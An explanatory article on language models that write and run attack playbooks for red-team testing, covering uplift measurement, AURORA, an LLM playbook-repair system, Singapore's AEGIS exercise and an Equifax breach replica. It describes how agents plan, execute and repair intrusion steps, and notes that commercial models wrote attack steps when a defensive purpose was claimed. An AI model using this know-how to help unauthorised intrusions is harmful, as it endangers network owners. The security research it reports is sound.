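# AI-written attack procedures: value for security testing and risk of helping attackers

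## Attack procedures, red-team exercises and what uplift means

An attack procedure is an ordered series of specific steps for breaking into a computer network or carrying out part of a break-in. Criminals and spies use these procedures, as do security teams who rehearse break-ins to test whether an organisation's defences would detect one. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write attack procedures and, when connected to the right software, carry them out. This could give defenders far more realistic tests, but it could also enable attacks by people who previously lacked the skill. Much of the public argument about which effect is larger depends on a few terms that people use loosely.

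### Tactics, techniques and procedures

The standard vocabulary comes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. The American non-profit MITRE started it in 2013 for a research project on detecting intruders who had got inside a network. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the attacker's goal, a technique as the means of reaching it, and a procedure as the specific implementation of the technique.

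Suppose an intruder wants to get into a company's systems. That goal is the tactic, and sending a deceptive email is one technique for achieving it. The procedure covers the remaining details: who gets the email, which supplier it claims to come from, what the attachment does when opened, and what the intruder does next if nobody opens it.

Testers and intruders both need the procedure because a technique's name doesn't tell them how to carry it out. A tester can't run the statement that a certain group "uses deceptive email". Security software reacts to particular events on particular machines, so one way of carrying out a technique may set off an alarm while another passes unnoticed. Somebody has to perform the steps to learn whether the alarm works. An intruder can look up the technique's name for free, but most of the work is in getting it to succeed on the target machines. Choi, Lee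 and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation*, point out that the same command can succeed or fail depending on the operating system version, security policy or network layout, and that one early failure can spoil every later step.

Attackers reuse procedures that work. *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026), by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, describes one campaign in which the attackers used the same six tools across thirteen software flaws. A defender who has rehearsed the steps that follow entry therefore has some protection even when the attackers get in a new way.

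### Rehearsing an intrusion

A red team is a group of people whom an organisation authorises to attack its systems. In a penetration test, the team looks for weaknesses and shows that they can be exploited. In adversary emulation, it reproduces the known behaviour of a particular attacker, usually from a threat report, a written account of a real intrusion or of the group behind it. According to *Bounty Hunter* (Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze, 2026), penetration tests tend to examine a narrow set of systems for vulnerabilities, while emulation follows the whole course of an attack and so tests the people and software that should detect it. Breach-and-attack simulation uses a program to run simulated attack steps repeatedly and record which ones the defences catch.

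Emulation tools run playbooks, which are ordered sets of attack steps that a machine can execute. The best-known tool is Caldera, an open-source platform from MITRE. Its server sends each step to a small program on the target machine, and that program runs the step and returns the output. Caldera's users call this program an agent, though it need not contain any AI. Atomic Red Team is a simpler tool, a library of small tests that a defender can run one at a time. It does not plan a sequence. Its tests cover 14 of ATT&CK's 15 tactics.

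Caldera can also choose its own sequence of actions. Users assign rewards to outcomes, such as copying sensitive files out of the network, and a planner looks for the actions that earn the most. But it picks from a library of about 1,700 ready-made actions, all for use after an intruder has got in. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues also complain that repeated runs of such tools generally produce the same sequence. This is a problem in training because trainees learn what to expect. Manual emulation avoids it but takes time and scarce expertise.

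Good playbooks are therefore scarce. Choi and colleagues note that the ATT&CK Evaluations Library, a public collection of complete attack scenarios, gained only 14 between 2019 and 2025, all built by hand. The incident-response firm Mandiant encountered 288 threat groups in its investigations in 2025 alone, 205 of them newly tracked, according to its *M-Trends 2026* report. The comparison is rough, because many groups behave alike and red teams keep private playbooks that no public count includes. But an organisation without its own red team depends largely on what others publish, so the shortage has created interest in systems that turn threat reports into playbooks automatically.

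### Measuring uplift

Whether the same systems help attackers is a question about uplift. In its usual sense the word means the change in what people can do that is due to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a primary term, on the ground that it leaves open how a study was set up, what quantity it estimates and even the direction of the effect. For attacks on networks a serviceable definition is

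uplift = chance of success with AI and the other available resources − chance of success with those other resources alone.

Measured uplift depends on what people can do without AI. Even without it, a would-be attacker has search engines, textbooks, video courses and free hacking tools. A study that compared people using AI with people using nothing would overstate uplift, because it would count help that a search engine could have supplied.

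Subtraction is one way to compare the two chances. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) instead proposes dividing the performance of the person with AI by the performance of the person alone, so that 1 means no help and 5 means a fivefold improvement. The two measures can rank the same results in opposite orders, as these invented numbers show.

| Invented task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
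|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 60% | 20 | 1.5 |
| Hard | 1% | 5% | 4 | 5 |

A headline about the hard task could accurately report either that AI makes attackers five times as likely to succeed or that 95% of them still fail. Among 1,000 people trying each task, AI adds 200 successes on the easy one and 40 on the hard one, and this difference is more useful than the ratio for predicting the number of incidents. The 40 may matter more if the hard task is breaking into a hospital and the easy one is defacing a hobby website, but judging that requires an estimate of harm, which neither the ratio nor the difference includes.

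The ratio has no unit, so it can be used to compare studies that score performance in quite different ways, but it is unstable when the baseline is low. If the hard task had 100 people in each group, one would succeed without AI and five with it. One more success by chance in the group without AI would cut the ratio from 5 to 2.5, but the gain only from 4 percentage points to 3. If nobody in that group succeeded, the ratio would be undefined. The tasks people worry about are those that novices almost never manage, so studies do best to report both raw success rates.

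Success per attempt is also only one of the things AI might change. It might make each attempt faster. It might let one attacker work on several targets at once, and it might draw in people who would otherwise not have tried. As a first approximation these multiply:

successful intrusions per month = attackers × attempts each makes in succession × targets each works on at once × chance of success.

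In an invented example, if 100 attackers each make two attempts a month, on one target at a time, with a 10% chance of success, there are 20 intrusions a month. If AI raises the number of attackers to 150, the attempts to three, the simultaneous targets to two and the chance of success to 12%, the total becomes 108. An experiment that measured only the chance of success would record a gain of two percentage points, although intrusions rose more than fivefold. The factors are also not independent. Newcomers are probably less able than existing attackers, so the average chance of success could fall while the number of intrusions rises.

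Defenders also gain from volume. A red team that can rehearse thirty intrusions a year instead of three benefits greatly, even if no single rehearsal is better than before.

### The earlier dispute over offensive tools

Security professionals were arguing about whether the value of attack tools for testing justifies the risk of helping attackers long before language models. Metasploit is a free framework for finding and exploiting weaknesses, and Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that red teams use to control machines they have broken into. Legitimate testers and criminals use both tools.

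Richard Bejtlich, in *Security community tools help intruders*, presents the case for publishing offensive security tools before arguing against it. Researchers say that they mostly recreate what the best attackers can already do, and that defenders learn to stop a tool by facing it in a test. They add that nobody can clearly separate offensive from defensive software, and that finding flaws improves security in the long run. Supporters also value the tools for training, and Paul Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, mentions that open tools bring newcomers into a profession short of staff.

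Bejtlich, a security strategist at the company Corelight, says he could accept most of this and still object. He argues that public tools save intruders the work of developing their own. They also give any criminal who downloads them abilities that only a few groups may have had before, and had used against a limited set of targets. And they make attacks harder to trace, because many attackers use the same tools. As an example of the last point, Litvak told The Daily Swig, in *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), that the group Turla had used Metasploit for its first entry, so that a failed attempt left only generic traces. Bejtlich doubted that anyone could persuade researchers to keep their tools private, and asked them to at least publish advice on detection with each release.

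The two camps disagree about the counterfactual in the uplift formula, which is what attackers would have managed with whatever else was available. In 2020 Litvak thought that "very little evidence actually exists" for either view. His study compared the code of about 80 open-source projects with thousands of malware samples from known groups, and added 29 script-based tools from published reports. He found that attackers at every level, from ransomware gangs to government agencies, reused public tools. The study could not show how many attacks would have failed without them, and Litvak himself said that hard data on the benefits was missing.

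Cobalt Strike is the best-documented case, and its sellers tried to control who got it. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, a 2019 blog post defending open tools, observed that the company checked its buyers, yet most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet were running cracked copies. In 2021 attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's public health service and took over more than 80% of its IT system, according to Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives*.

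In 2023, Microsoft and Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, began using court orders and takedown notices against cracked copies of the tool. Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that the number of unauthorised copies in circulation fell by 80% in two years. Fortra has an interest in that figure, but Mandiant also found a decline. Beacon, the Cobalt Strike component that runs on a victim's machine, appeared in 28% of Mandiant's investigations in 2021 and 2% in 2025. The takedowns cannot explain all of this decline, because half of it had happened by 2022, before the takedowns began.

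Attackers also had other tools to turn to. In Mandiant's ransomware cases of 2025, the backdoor from AdaptixC2, a free penetration-testing framework, turned up in 5% of intrusions. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports that Cobalt Strike still accounted for more than half of the control servers that the company linked to offensive tools, with Metasploit second at over 10%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Mandiant counts break-ins it has investigated, whereas a control server visible on the internet may belong to a legitimate red team. Pressure on Cobalt Strike probably reduced its criminal use, and some of that use moved to other tools, so I would not call control simply a success or a failure.

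### Advisers and agents

Unlike Metasploit, a language model can explain its output, adapt to the case at hand and, increasingly, do the work itself. How much this helps a novice depends on which of two roles the model plays.

When a language model acts as an adviser, it answers questions, and the person runs the commands and comes back to ask about any errors. Somebody who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, or does not know which part of an error message matters, gets stuck even with a well-informed adviser. An agent is a language model that runs the tools itself, reads the results and chooses the next step, over many steps and with little human input. The agent also makes the fiddly repairs that Choi and colleagues describe, which are needed when a command fails because the machine is not quite as expected. Some arrangements are in between, such as an agent that waits for a person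 to approve each action.

What an uplift study measures depends on its baseline. Suppose a novice alone succeeds at an attack 5% of the time, an agent alone 40%, and the two together 42%. The pair succeeds 8.4 times as often as the novice, which could be mistaken for a large improvement in human ability. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* offers a second ratio for such cases, which divides the pair's performance by that of whichever partner does better alone. Here that ratio is 1.05, so the person contributes almost nothing beyond the decision to attack.

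RAND, an American research organisation, found no statistically significant uplift from AI assistance in a trial with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026 (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). But Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), also at RAND, concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that by April 2026 agents had made offensive abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. Evidence from 2025 about AI advisers is therefore a poor guide to what a novice can do with an agent.

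## Turning threat reports into test attacks: AURORA and a 2026 successor

To turn a threat report into a playbook that a machine can run, somebody has to find the attacker's steps in the prose, supply missing details and put the steps in an order that works. Language models can now do much of this. In AURORA, a research system first described in 2024, a model reads the reports and a separate planning program assembles the attack from existing tools. In the system that Choi and colleagues published in July 2026, a model writes every step itself and then tries to repair the ones that fail.

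### How AURORA plans an attack

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) built AURORA, described in *From Sands to Mansions*, to remedy a shortage of attack data. They complain that academic researchers still test detection systems on outdated benchmarks.

According to its project site, AURORA first uses fixed rules and a language model to convert the documentation of third-party attack tools into a library of structured actions. Choi and colleagues report that the library contains 5,555 actions. Each entry records what must be true before the action can work (its preconditions) and what becomes true afterwards (its effects). A language model then extracts the attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures from a threat report.

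The planner that puts the actions in order is a conventional search program, of a kind much older than language models. It keeps a set of facts, S. It may use an action *a* only if S already contains all of the action's preconditions, and it then adds the action's effects to the set:

if pre(*a*) ⊆ S, then S becomes S ∪ eff(*a*).

Effects can also delete facts, which this simplified version leaves out. Suppose a report mentions only that the attackers stole a document. Copying a document off a machine requires control of the machine and knowledge of where the document is. If the planner starts with control but without the location, it must first add a search of the machine's files, even though the report doesn't mention one. Many sequences usually meet the logical requirements, so the planner also receives rewards for using techniques that appear in the report, which steers it towards sequences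 that resemble what the real attackers did.

The logic guarantees only that the plan is consistent with the library. If the language model omitted a precondition when it described a tool, a valid plan can still fail on the machine. The planner also needs initial facts, and Wang and colleagues assume that the target network is known.

AURORA then sets up virtual machines for the attack to run against, executes the plan and records what happens. According to the site, execution is semi-automatic, so a person still has to help. Choi and colleagues found scripts that stop and prompt the operator to do something by hand.

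### What the new attacks revealed about detectors

Wang and colleagues applied AURORA to 250 threat reports, and the project's site now offers more than 1,000 attack sequences. They used the resulting data to test three intrusion detection systems, including NoDoze and FLASH. These systems record which programs start other programs, which files each program opens and which addresses it contacts. They link these events into a graph and look for parts that seem abnormal. Wang and colleagues reported that the detectors performed worse on the new attacks.

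That is a useful warning to anyone relying on scores from older benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence that AURORA's attacks are unusually hard to detect. An article published by USENIX, an association for computing researchers, says that studies of these detectors divide, prepare and label their data differently, even when they start from the same dataset, and concludes that comparing the methods fairly is impossible. Some of the detectors also do badly on other datasets. In *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of how researchers evaluate them, the final version of FLASH made about 15 correct detections and 47,000 false ones on a dataset called ATLASv2, or roughly 3,200 false alerts for every real one. On another, Carbanak v2, it made about 83 correct detections and 585,000 false ones. A detector this unreliable could fail on AURORA's attacks even if they weren't especially realistic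 or new.

### Writing, running and repairing a playbook

Choi and colleagues start from a threat report and a security operator's description of the test network, which lists its addresses, operating system versions, installed software and user accounts.

A language model reads the report in chunks and extracts the attacker's goals, leaving out details specific to the original victim. It then combines these goals with the network description to write concrete steps, each labeled with an ATT&CK technique and the earlier steps it depends on. The system puts the steps in order, converts them into a Caldera playbook and runs it. If a step fails, the system sorts the failure into one of four broad types: faulty syntax, missing permissions or other prerequisites, missing files or network resources, and timeouts. It sends the failed step back to the model with the error and the history of earlier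 repairs, and repeats this up to three times.

The 11 reports in the main experiment came from the Korea Internet & Security Agency and covered real incidents, including ransomware, espionage and the surveillance of an individual. They averaged 41.5 pages and gave much more specific detail than most public reports, including file paths and what the attackers had typed. Choi and colleagues ran each report five times with each of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the same design would probably do better with a current model.

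Three measures matter for reading the results. The execution rate is the share of steps that ran successfully. Precision and recall compare the techniques in the playbook with those in the report:

precision = techniques in both ÷ techniques in the playbook

recall = techniques in both ÷ techniques in the report.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the best overall result. Its playbooks averaged 27.3 steps, of which 84.22% (about 23) ran after repairs, with a precision of 73.95% and a recall of 52.48%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher execution rate, 87.86%, but its playbooks followed the reports less closely and averaged only 13.3 steps, of which about 12 ran. A model can raise its execution rate by attempting less, so the rate is of little use without playbook length and recall.

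Most of the steps that ran did not need repair. About 19 of Claude's 27 steps ran at the first attempt, and retries added another four. Over all the runs with Claude, the system fixed 156 of 476 failures, or about a third. The largest gain, 34 percentage points on a ransomware report, came mostly from correcting a single formatting mistake that the model had made repeatedly and could fix the same way each time. Retries helped much less when the causes of failure varied or when an early step broke the ones after it.

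Writing and repairing a playbook took Claude 197 seconds on average and cost $0.35 in model fees. The full cycle, including the time to run the steps, took about 23 minutes. Choi and colleagues compared this with the ATT&CK Evaluations Library, which gained a new scenario about every 5.1 months. The saving is surely large, but nobody has measured it properly. The library's publication rate is a poor guide to how long an expert needs to write a playbook, and Choi and colleagues found no earlier study that measured this. Their own figure also leaves out the operator's work in building and describing the network.

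### The comparison with AURORA

For a direct comparison, Choi and colleagues took ten reports that the AURORA project had used to check its accuracy. They used the Windows environment that the project supplies to run both AURORA's published attack sequences and playbooks that their own system had written with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Average over ten reports | AURORA | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
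| Steps per playbook | 24.7 | 29.0 |
| Steps that ran before repairs | 60.72% | 32.90% |
| Steps that ran after repairs | no repairs | 65.17% |
| Precision | 28.25% | 27.31% |
| Recall | 23.85% | 34.71% |

In the main result, 65.17% of one system's steps ran (189 of 290), compared with 60.72% of the other's (150 of 247). This difference is too small to establish that either system is better at producing steps that run. Even if every step were an independent trial, the standard error of the difference would be about four percentage points, roughly the size of the gap. The uncertainty is larger because steps in the same playbook tend to fail together. The newer system had the higher execution rate on five reports, AURORA on four, and they tied on one.

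The figures before repairs are more informative. AURORA draws on a library of actions already known to work, and about three-fifths of its steps ran without repair. When a model wrote the steps from scratch, only a third did, and it needed feedback from the machine to catch up.

Choi and colleagues say that when a step fails, AURORA moves on to the next one, whereas Wang and colleagues say it makes a new plan. The comparison used sequences that AURORA had already generated, so any re-planning may have had no chance to help.

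The newer system also did much worse on these ten reports than on the Korean ones. Its execution rate fell from 84% to 65%, and its recall from 52% to 35%. Choi and colleagues suggest that the shorter length of these reports explains much of the drop in execution rate. Reports in AURORA's dataset average about 5,600 words, compared with 31,000 for the Korean ones, and a model with fewer details to copy has to guess more. A defender who relies on ordinary public reporting can therefore expect results closer to the lower figures.

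### Labels can match when behaviour does not

Precision and recall both depend on technique labels, but a correctly labelled step may still behave differently from the attacker's. *Graph-Based Structural Evaluation of LLM-Translated Adversary Emulation Procedures* (Elmisery, 2026) examined this problem in a 29-step plan that a language model had translated from Windows to Linux. The plan was modelled on the ransomware group ALPHV, also known as BlackCat. Defenders want such translations because many run both systems, while a plan usually covers only one. But the model may rename the tools and keep the Windows logic, in which case the plan tests very little on Linux.

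Elmisery represented each version of the plan as a graph and counted the fewest changes needed to turn one graph into the other. The comparison covered tactics, techniques, the traces each step should leave for defenders to observe, and the type of log where a detection rule would look for those traces. Two graphs that need no changes have a similarity of 1.

Tactics, techniques and log types all scored 1, a perfect match. Observable traces scored 0.897, because in three of the 29 steps the expected traces had changed or could not be identified. But the plan scored only 0.43 for technical realism, where the method required 0.99. The best composite score was 0.674, below the 0.80 that Elmisery had set for putting a plan into use. Some steps had also changed in substance, even though the overall pattern of labels suggested a faithful copy. One step, for example, used stored passwords in the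 original but looked for other machines in the translation.

The study covers a single plan, and the author chose the thresholds. Still, it shows why the 52% recall that Choi and colleagues report is hard to convert into a percentage of the attacker's behaviour. Some matching labels may be attached to steps that differ from the original. The error can also go in the other direction, because Choi and colleagues found techniques that seemed to be missing when the model had merged two actions into one step and labelled only one of them.

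### What a defender learns from passing

Suppose a threat report names 36 techniques, and a playbook of about 27 steps matches the average scores from the main experiment. The playbook would contain about 26 different techniques, 19 of which appear in the report. If those 19 run successfully at the same rate as steps overall, about 16 would work. A security team that detects all 16 has evidence about 44% of the report's techniques and none about the other 20.

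For one of the Korean reports, which describes an intrusion that began with deceptive emails, Claude's playbooks had the highest execution rate of all, 96%, but contained on average only 42% of the report's techniques. In one playbook that Choi and colleagues examined closely, 19 techniques matched the report and 35 were missing. The playbook followed the main line of the attack but left out several of the more advanced techniques.

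A step that "ran successfully" may also be only a harmless placeholder, which the system allows the model to write where a real step is impossible. Choi and colleagues report that all 11 playbooks achieved the attacker's final goal, such as sending data out of the network, but they counted the goal as achieved if a step with the right tactic and technique ran. This does not establish that the earlier steps made the final one possible, because the network description already contains much of what a real attacker would have to discover. For example, a step that logs in with a listed password can succeed even if the step meant to steal that password has failed.

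The test network was easier to attack than most real ones. It passed 91% of the items on a Korean government security checklist, and Choi and colleagues consider it adequately secured, but the failed items included missing security patches and inactive firewalls. They had also turned off security software such as Microsoft's built-in antivirus. This was reasonable, since they wanted to measure the quality of the playbooks, but it means the 84% is not an estimate of how many steps would get past working defences.

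For these reasons, defenders learn more from a missed attack than from a detected one. If a step did what the attacker did and no alarm sounded, the team has found a specific gap it can fix. An alarm shows at most that the team can detect that way of carrying out the technique on that machine. Caldera's own software may even have triggered the alarm while the attack step went undetected. The team can't conclude anything from a step that never ran until it finds out whether a defence blocked it or the model wrote it badly.

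A team that understands these limits can still get a lot from a test that costs 35 cents in model fees. It can repeat the test after every change to its network and use the list of missing techniques to decide what its experts should write by hand. Repeated tests are limited, however, because the system produces only one playbook per report, with the steps in a single order. The dependencies between steps would often allow several orders, but Choi and colleagues leave generating alternatives to future work.

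### What an intruder would lack

Both systems give the attacking side advantages that an outsider wouldn't have. AURORA's planner has information about the network. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, the operator described the network, installed the Caldera software on the first machine, and set up a server to deliver files and receive stolen data. The operator also provided any particular web server or shared folder that a scenario needed. The repair process needs the output that the installed software sends back.

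Threat reports cannot supply the missing information, because they describe somebody else's network, and public databases built from them are vague even about that. *AutoSUT* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) measured how much of a target environment one could reconstruct from the structured data in ATT&CK. All 691 active techniques in the catalogue for business networks list a general platform, such as Windows, but none has an entry in the field for more specific system requirements. Version details are missing from 97.6% of the entries for attackers' software, and only about one campaign in ten is linked to an identified software flaw. The paper focuses on defenders who have to build a test network, and it shows that several quite different networks can fit the same evidence. The gap also affects intruders, who can't choose the network and have to find out what is there.

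An outsider therefore could not feed a threat report into either system and expect it to break into a chosen company. Errors also compound when steps depend on one another. If an attack needed ten steps to work, and each had an independent 84% chance, it would succeed about 18% of the time. This is only a rough illustration, because real failures are not independent, but it shows why the execution rate for single steps is not the success rate for whole intrusions.

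The head start matters much less once an intruder is inside. Someone who has tricked an employee, bought stolen access or already works for the company can run steps on a machine there and read the results. From that machine, the intruder can learn many of the facts that the operator wrote down for the experiment. The intruder must still turn a general account of an attack into steps that work on these particular machines, and fix them when they don't. These systems automate that work, which used to require experience.

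Low recall would not hinder an intruder either. A defender emulating a particular group needs the playbook to match that group's behaviour, but an intruder needs only one route that works, from any report or none. Precision and recall therefore measure how good a playbook is as a rehearsal and give almost no information about how dangerous it would be if an attacker used it. Neither paper tested that danger, which would require people without the network description or the installed software, working against active defences.

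The defender's head start in knowing the network may also shrink. Choi and colleagues suggest that future versions could save the operator work by having autonomous AI agents write the network description. Intruders would also want an agent that can describe an unfamiliar network. AURORA's lead author has meanwhile turned to penetration testing. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviews and tests existing systems, and describes fully automated penetration testing as still a significant research challenge in March 2026.

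### What the researchers released

The AURORA project openly publishes its attack sequences, the scripts that run them and the virtual machines they run against. The MIT License lets anyone use, change and redistribute the material, and downloading it requires no proof of identity or purpose. Wang and colleagues discuss ethics in their paper. According to the project's site, the sequences are intended for education, research and testing, and the author does not condone illegal use.

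The case for this release is fairly strong. Other researchers can check the results, as Choi and colleagues did, and public attack data is scarce. The sequences rely on tools that were already public, and the scripts are written for the target machines released with them, so an intruder would have to adapt them to a different network. The release does save an intruder some work in assembling separate tools into a complete attack, though how much is unknown. Bejtlich objected to this kind of saving in the earlier dispute over offensive tools.

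Choi and colleagues include no ethics statement and do not say whether they will release their system, although an appendix contains examples of its instructions and output. They also do not mention any refusals by the four commercial models, all of which wrote attack steps for the experiment. The requests included a defensive purpose and a description of a test network, both of which an intruder could make up.

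## Building attacks for practice networks: Singapore's 2025 exercise and the Equifax replica

A practice network, or cyber range, is a simulated computer network on which defenders train and researchers try out attacks. In 2025, the Singapore Armed Forces gave an AI system full access to such a network to prepare attacks for a national exercise. The same year, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic gave language models much less information and asked them to repeat the Equifax data breach on a replica of the company's network.

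### A national exercise with AI-generated attacks

Singapore's Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise (CIDeX) ran from 11 to 14 November 2025. More than 250 people from the armed forces, the country's cyber security agency and 33 other organisations took part, according to the defence ministry (MINDEF) release *AI-Enabled Capabilities and Collaboration with Industry Elevate Defence of Critical Infrastructure* (2025). Teams of defenders, known as blue teams, protected office networks and test versions of power and rail systems while the exercise planners attacked them.

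*AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert red-teamers spent up to 30 person-months preparing two attack paths for a three-day scenario at CIDeX 2025. An attack path is a procedure for moving from one machine to another until reaching a chosen target. Tung and colleagues, who work at the armed forces' cyber range, built AEGIS to have a language model do much of this work. They say it cuts the effort from months to days.

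The paper doesn't include the number of days or a timed comparison. AEGIS also produced less than the experts did. Its two scenarios compromised three and four machines, while the two human-written ones compromised 11 and 28. The human-written scenarios also included ways for the intruder to keep access after a restart or a password change, which AEGIS does not generate. Staff still had to choose among the generated paths, and the model needed some guidance to get its attacks past security software. MINDEF says planners also built on and refined the AI tool's suggestions. The time saved is probably still large, but part of it comes from AEGIS doing less than the experts did.

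MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the 2025 exercise a pilot and describes plans for an upgraded range that can use AI to simulate more sophisticated attacks at scale.

### Why knowing the network helped

Before designing AEGIS, Tung and colleagues tried two existing AI tools on the exercise's office network. The network had 46 machines in four zones: 30 staff computers, 11 servers and five pieces of network equipment. One tool was made for penetration testing and the other was a general coding agent. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had to discover the network while attacking it. Each tool ran three times, and technical problems stopped each run after 2 to 5.5 hours.

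Both tools found machines and possible weaknesses. The penetration-testing tool never broke into anything. The coding agent broke into one machine in every run but never moved on to a second. It lost its connection eight times in all, and each time it broke in again instead of making the connection more stable.

Tung and colleagues blame the tools' poor judgement, because both tools kept track of what they had found. For example, the tools ruled out attacks without trying them and kept pursuing unpromising leads. This diagnosis relies on the researchers' opinion of what a skilled tester would have done, because they did not have a person attempt the same task under the same conditions.

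AEGIS avoids some of these mistakes by dividing the work into stages. It first logs in to the machines with the owner's credentials and lists their software and the connections between the machines. Next, it looks for published attacks that might work and tests each one separately. It then searches for a complete path by carrying out the attacks that passed.

Testing attacks separately saves a lot of time, because each attempt takes 10 to 20 minutes. If a path has four steps and each step has five candidate attacks, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible sequences, far too many to run. Testing the 20 candidates one at a time takes about five hours, and if two work for each step, only 2⁴ = 16 sequences are left. An outsider can't take this shortcut, because testing an attack on a machine deep inside the network requires getting there first. The owner can also check the target to see whether an attack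 worked, instead of relying on the model's account, and so catch mistakes before later steps depend on them.

The comparison between AEGIS and the two tools does not show how much of the improvement came from inside knowledge, because AEGIS also used a different language model and had a purpose-built design. Running AEGIS with and without the owner's access would have been a cleaner test. Tung and colleagues describe their trial of the existing tools as exploratory and expect the advantage of inside knowledge to shrink as models improve.

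AEGIS also found mistakes in the exercise network that nobody had planted, including default passwords and firewall rules that let too much through. For an organisation that owns a real network, a list of such mistakes may be more useful than a training scenario, because staff can start fixing them the same day.

### What the participants rated

Six blue teams each faced three scenarios over three days. Humans wrote two of them, which were the same for every team. The third came from AEGIS. Three teams got a version that combined two short attack paths, and the other three got a single longer path. Tung and colleagues had picked these paths from several that AEGIS generated.

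The day after the exercise, participants filled in a questionnaire about all three scenarios without knowing which one was AI-generated. It had 12 statements, which they rated on a seven-point scale. The statements covered four dimensions:

- perceived learning, meaning whether people felt they understood the threat better and were more confident in their role
- engagement, meaning how absorbed and interested they were
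- believability, meaning whether the attacker's strategy and actions seemed real and logical
- challenge, meaning how hard the scenario made them think and work.

Of the 129 people invited, 84 answered, and the analysis used 75 of them. Each rated three scenarios, which gave 225 sets of ratings.

An ordinary statistical test asks whether two averages differ. A failure to find a difference may only mean that too few people took part, so Tung and colleagues used an equivalence test instead. It starts by assuming that the scenarios do differ by a meaningful amount and asks whether the data rule that out. The size of the difference is

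d = (average AI rating − average human rating) ÷ standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary. The test has two halves. One has to rule out that d is −0.5 or lower, and the other that it is +0.5 or higher. Since the standard deviation here was close to one point, "comparable to human-authored" means that the average ratings differed by less than about half a point on a seven-point scale.

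| Dimension | Human-written | AI-generated | d | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived learning | 5.51 | 5.48 | −0.026 | −0.27 to 0.22 |
| Engagement | 5.40 | 5.44 | +0.040 | −0.19 to 0.27 |
| Believability | 5.69 | 5.66 | −0.032 | −0.26 to 0.20 |
| Challenge | 5.51 | 5.50 | −0.015 | −0.24 to 0.21 |

All four dimensions passed easily. The missing answers are unlikely to have hidden a large difference. If all 54 people left out of the analysis had rated the AI scenario a full point below the human ones, the average gap would have been about 0.4 points. That is still just under the limit, but the test would probably no longer have been conclusive.

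A more serious doubt is that the questionnaire may not distinguish good scenarios from poor ones. Between 76% and 83% of the variation in ratings came from differences between people, with some rating everything high and others rating everything low. Ratings on the four dimensions were also strongly correlated (0.83 to 0.90), so the four passes are closer to one result than to four independent ones. Participants may have been rating the exercise as a whole, especially since they looked back on all three scenarios at once.

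Including a deliberately weak scenario would have helped settle this. If participants had rated it lower, their equal ratings for the other scenarios would be much stronger evidence. The two human-written scenarios were so different from each other that they might also have served as a check, but the paper reports only their combined average.

Seventy-five people are enough to compare these particular attacks, but two AI scenarios and two human ones are also too few to draw a conclusion about AI-generated attacks in general. Tung and colleagues acknowledge that four paths from a single exercise cannot support claims about patterns, and that the findings may not carry over to other exercises.

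### Ratings and later detection

Even a perfect questionnaire would not show that the participants became better at catching intruders. The two statements on perceived learning measured whether people felt that they understood more and were more confident, and people can feel that way after an enjoyable exercise but still miss the next attack.

Tung and colleagues cite classroom research that found the feeling of learning can differ from actual learning. They argue that exercises are different because the debriefing gives people concrete feedback on how they did. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The paper does not report how many attack steps each team detected, how long detection took or how accurate the teams' incident reports were.

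A direct test would randomly assign some teams to train on AI-generated attacks and others to train on human-written ones. Weeks later, both groups would face the same unfamiliar attack, and the researchers would compare how much of it each group detected and how quickly. The test would also need a third group with no training, because if the first two performed equally well, both kinds of attack might have helped or neither might have. CIDeX takes place once a year and had six teams in the AEGIS study, so collecting enough results would take several years.

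The lack of such evidence matters because Tung and colleagues suggest that simpler attack paths may be enough for training, given that participants did not rate the more elaborate human scenarios higher. But a team that never faces an intruder who has arranged to keep access gets no practice at finding and removing that access. If that practice is useful, a team without it should do worse against a real intruder, even if participants rated the simpler scenarios just as highly. For now, the results support using AI-generated attacks alongside human-written ones, and give little reason to drop the human-written ones.

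### Replaying the Equifax breach

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic instead asked whether a language model could carry out a whole intrusion on a network it had not seen before. Their main example was the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. According to *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), the attackers entered through two web servers, using a flaw that had been publicly known for two months. On one server they found unprotected passwords, which they used to reach the databases behind it and copy data from 48 of them.

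The researchers built a simulated network with the same weaknesses. They later expanded the set to 40 networks, each with 22 to 50 machines. With only standard hacking tools and instructions that an expert had helped to write, Claude Sonnet 4 obtained at least one of the valuable files or machines on three of the 40 networks. With a toolkit called Incalmo, it did so on 37.

With the Incalmo toolkit, the model chooses a general task, such as looking for machines or moving to a particular one, and ordinary software carries it out using methods its programmers know to be reliable. The toolkit also records what the attack has found, so the model can look facts up instead of searching through pages of old output. In the Equifax replica, the model did not have to write the attack, but it did decide to switch to the other web server after breaking into one and finding no way further into the network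 from there.

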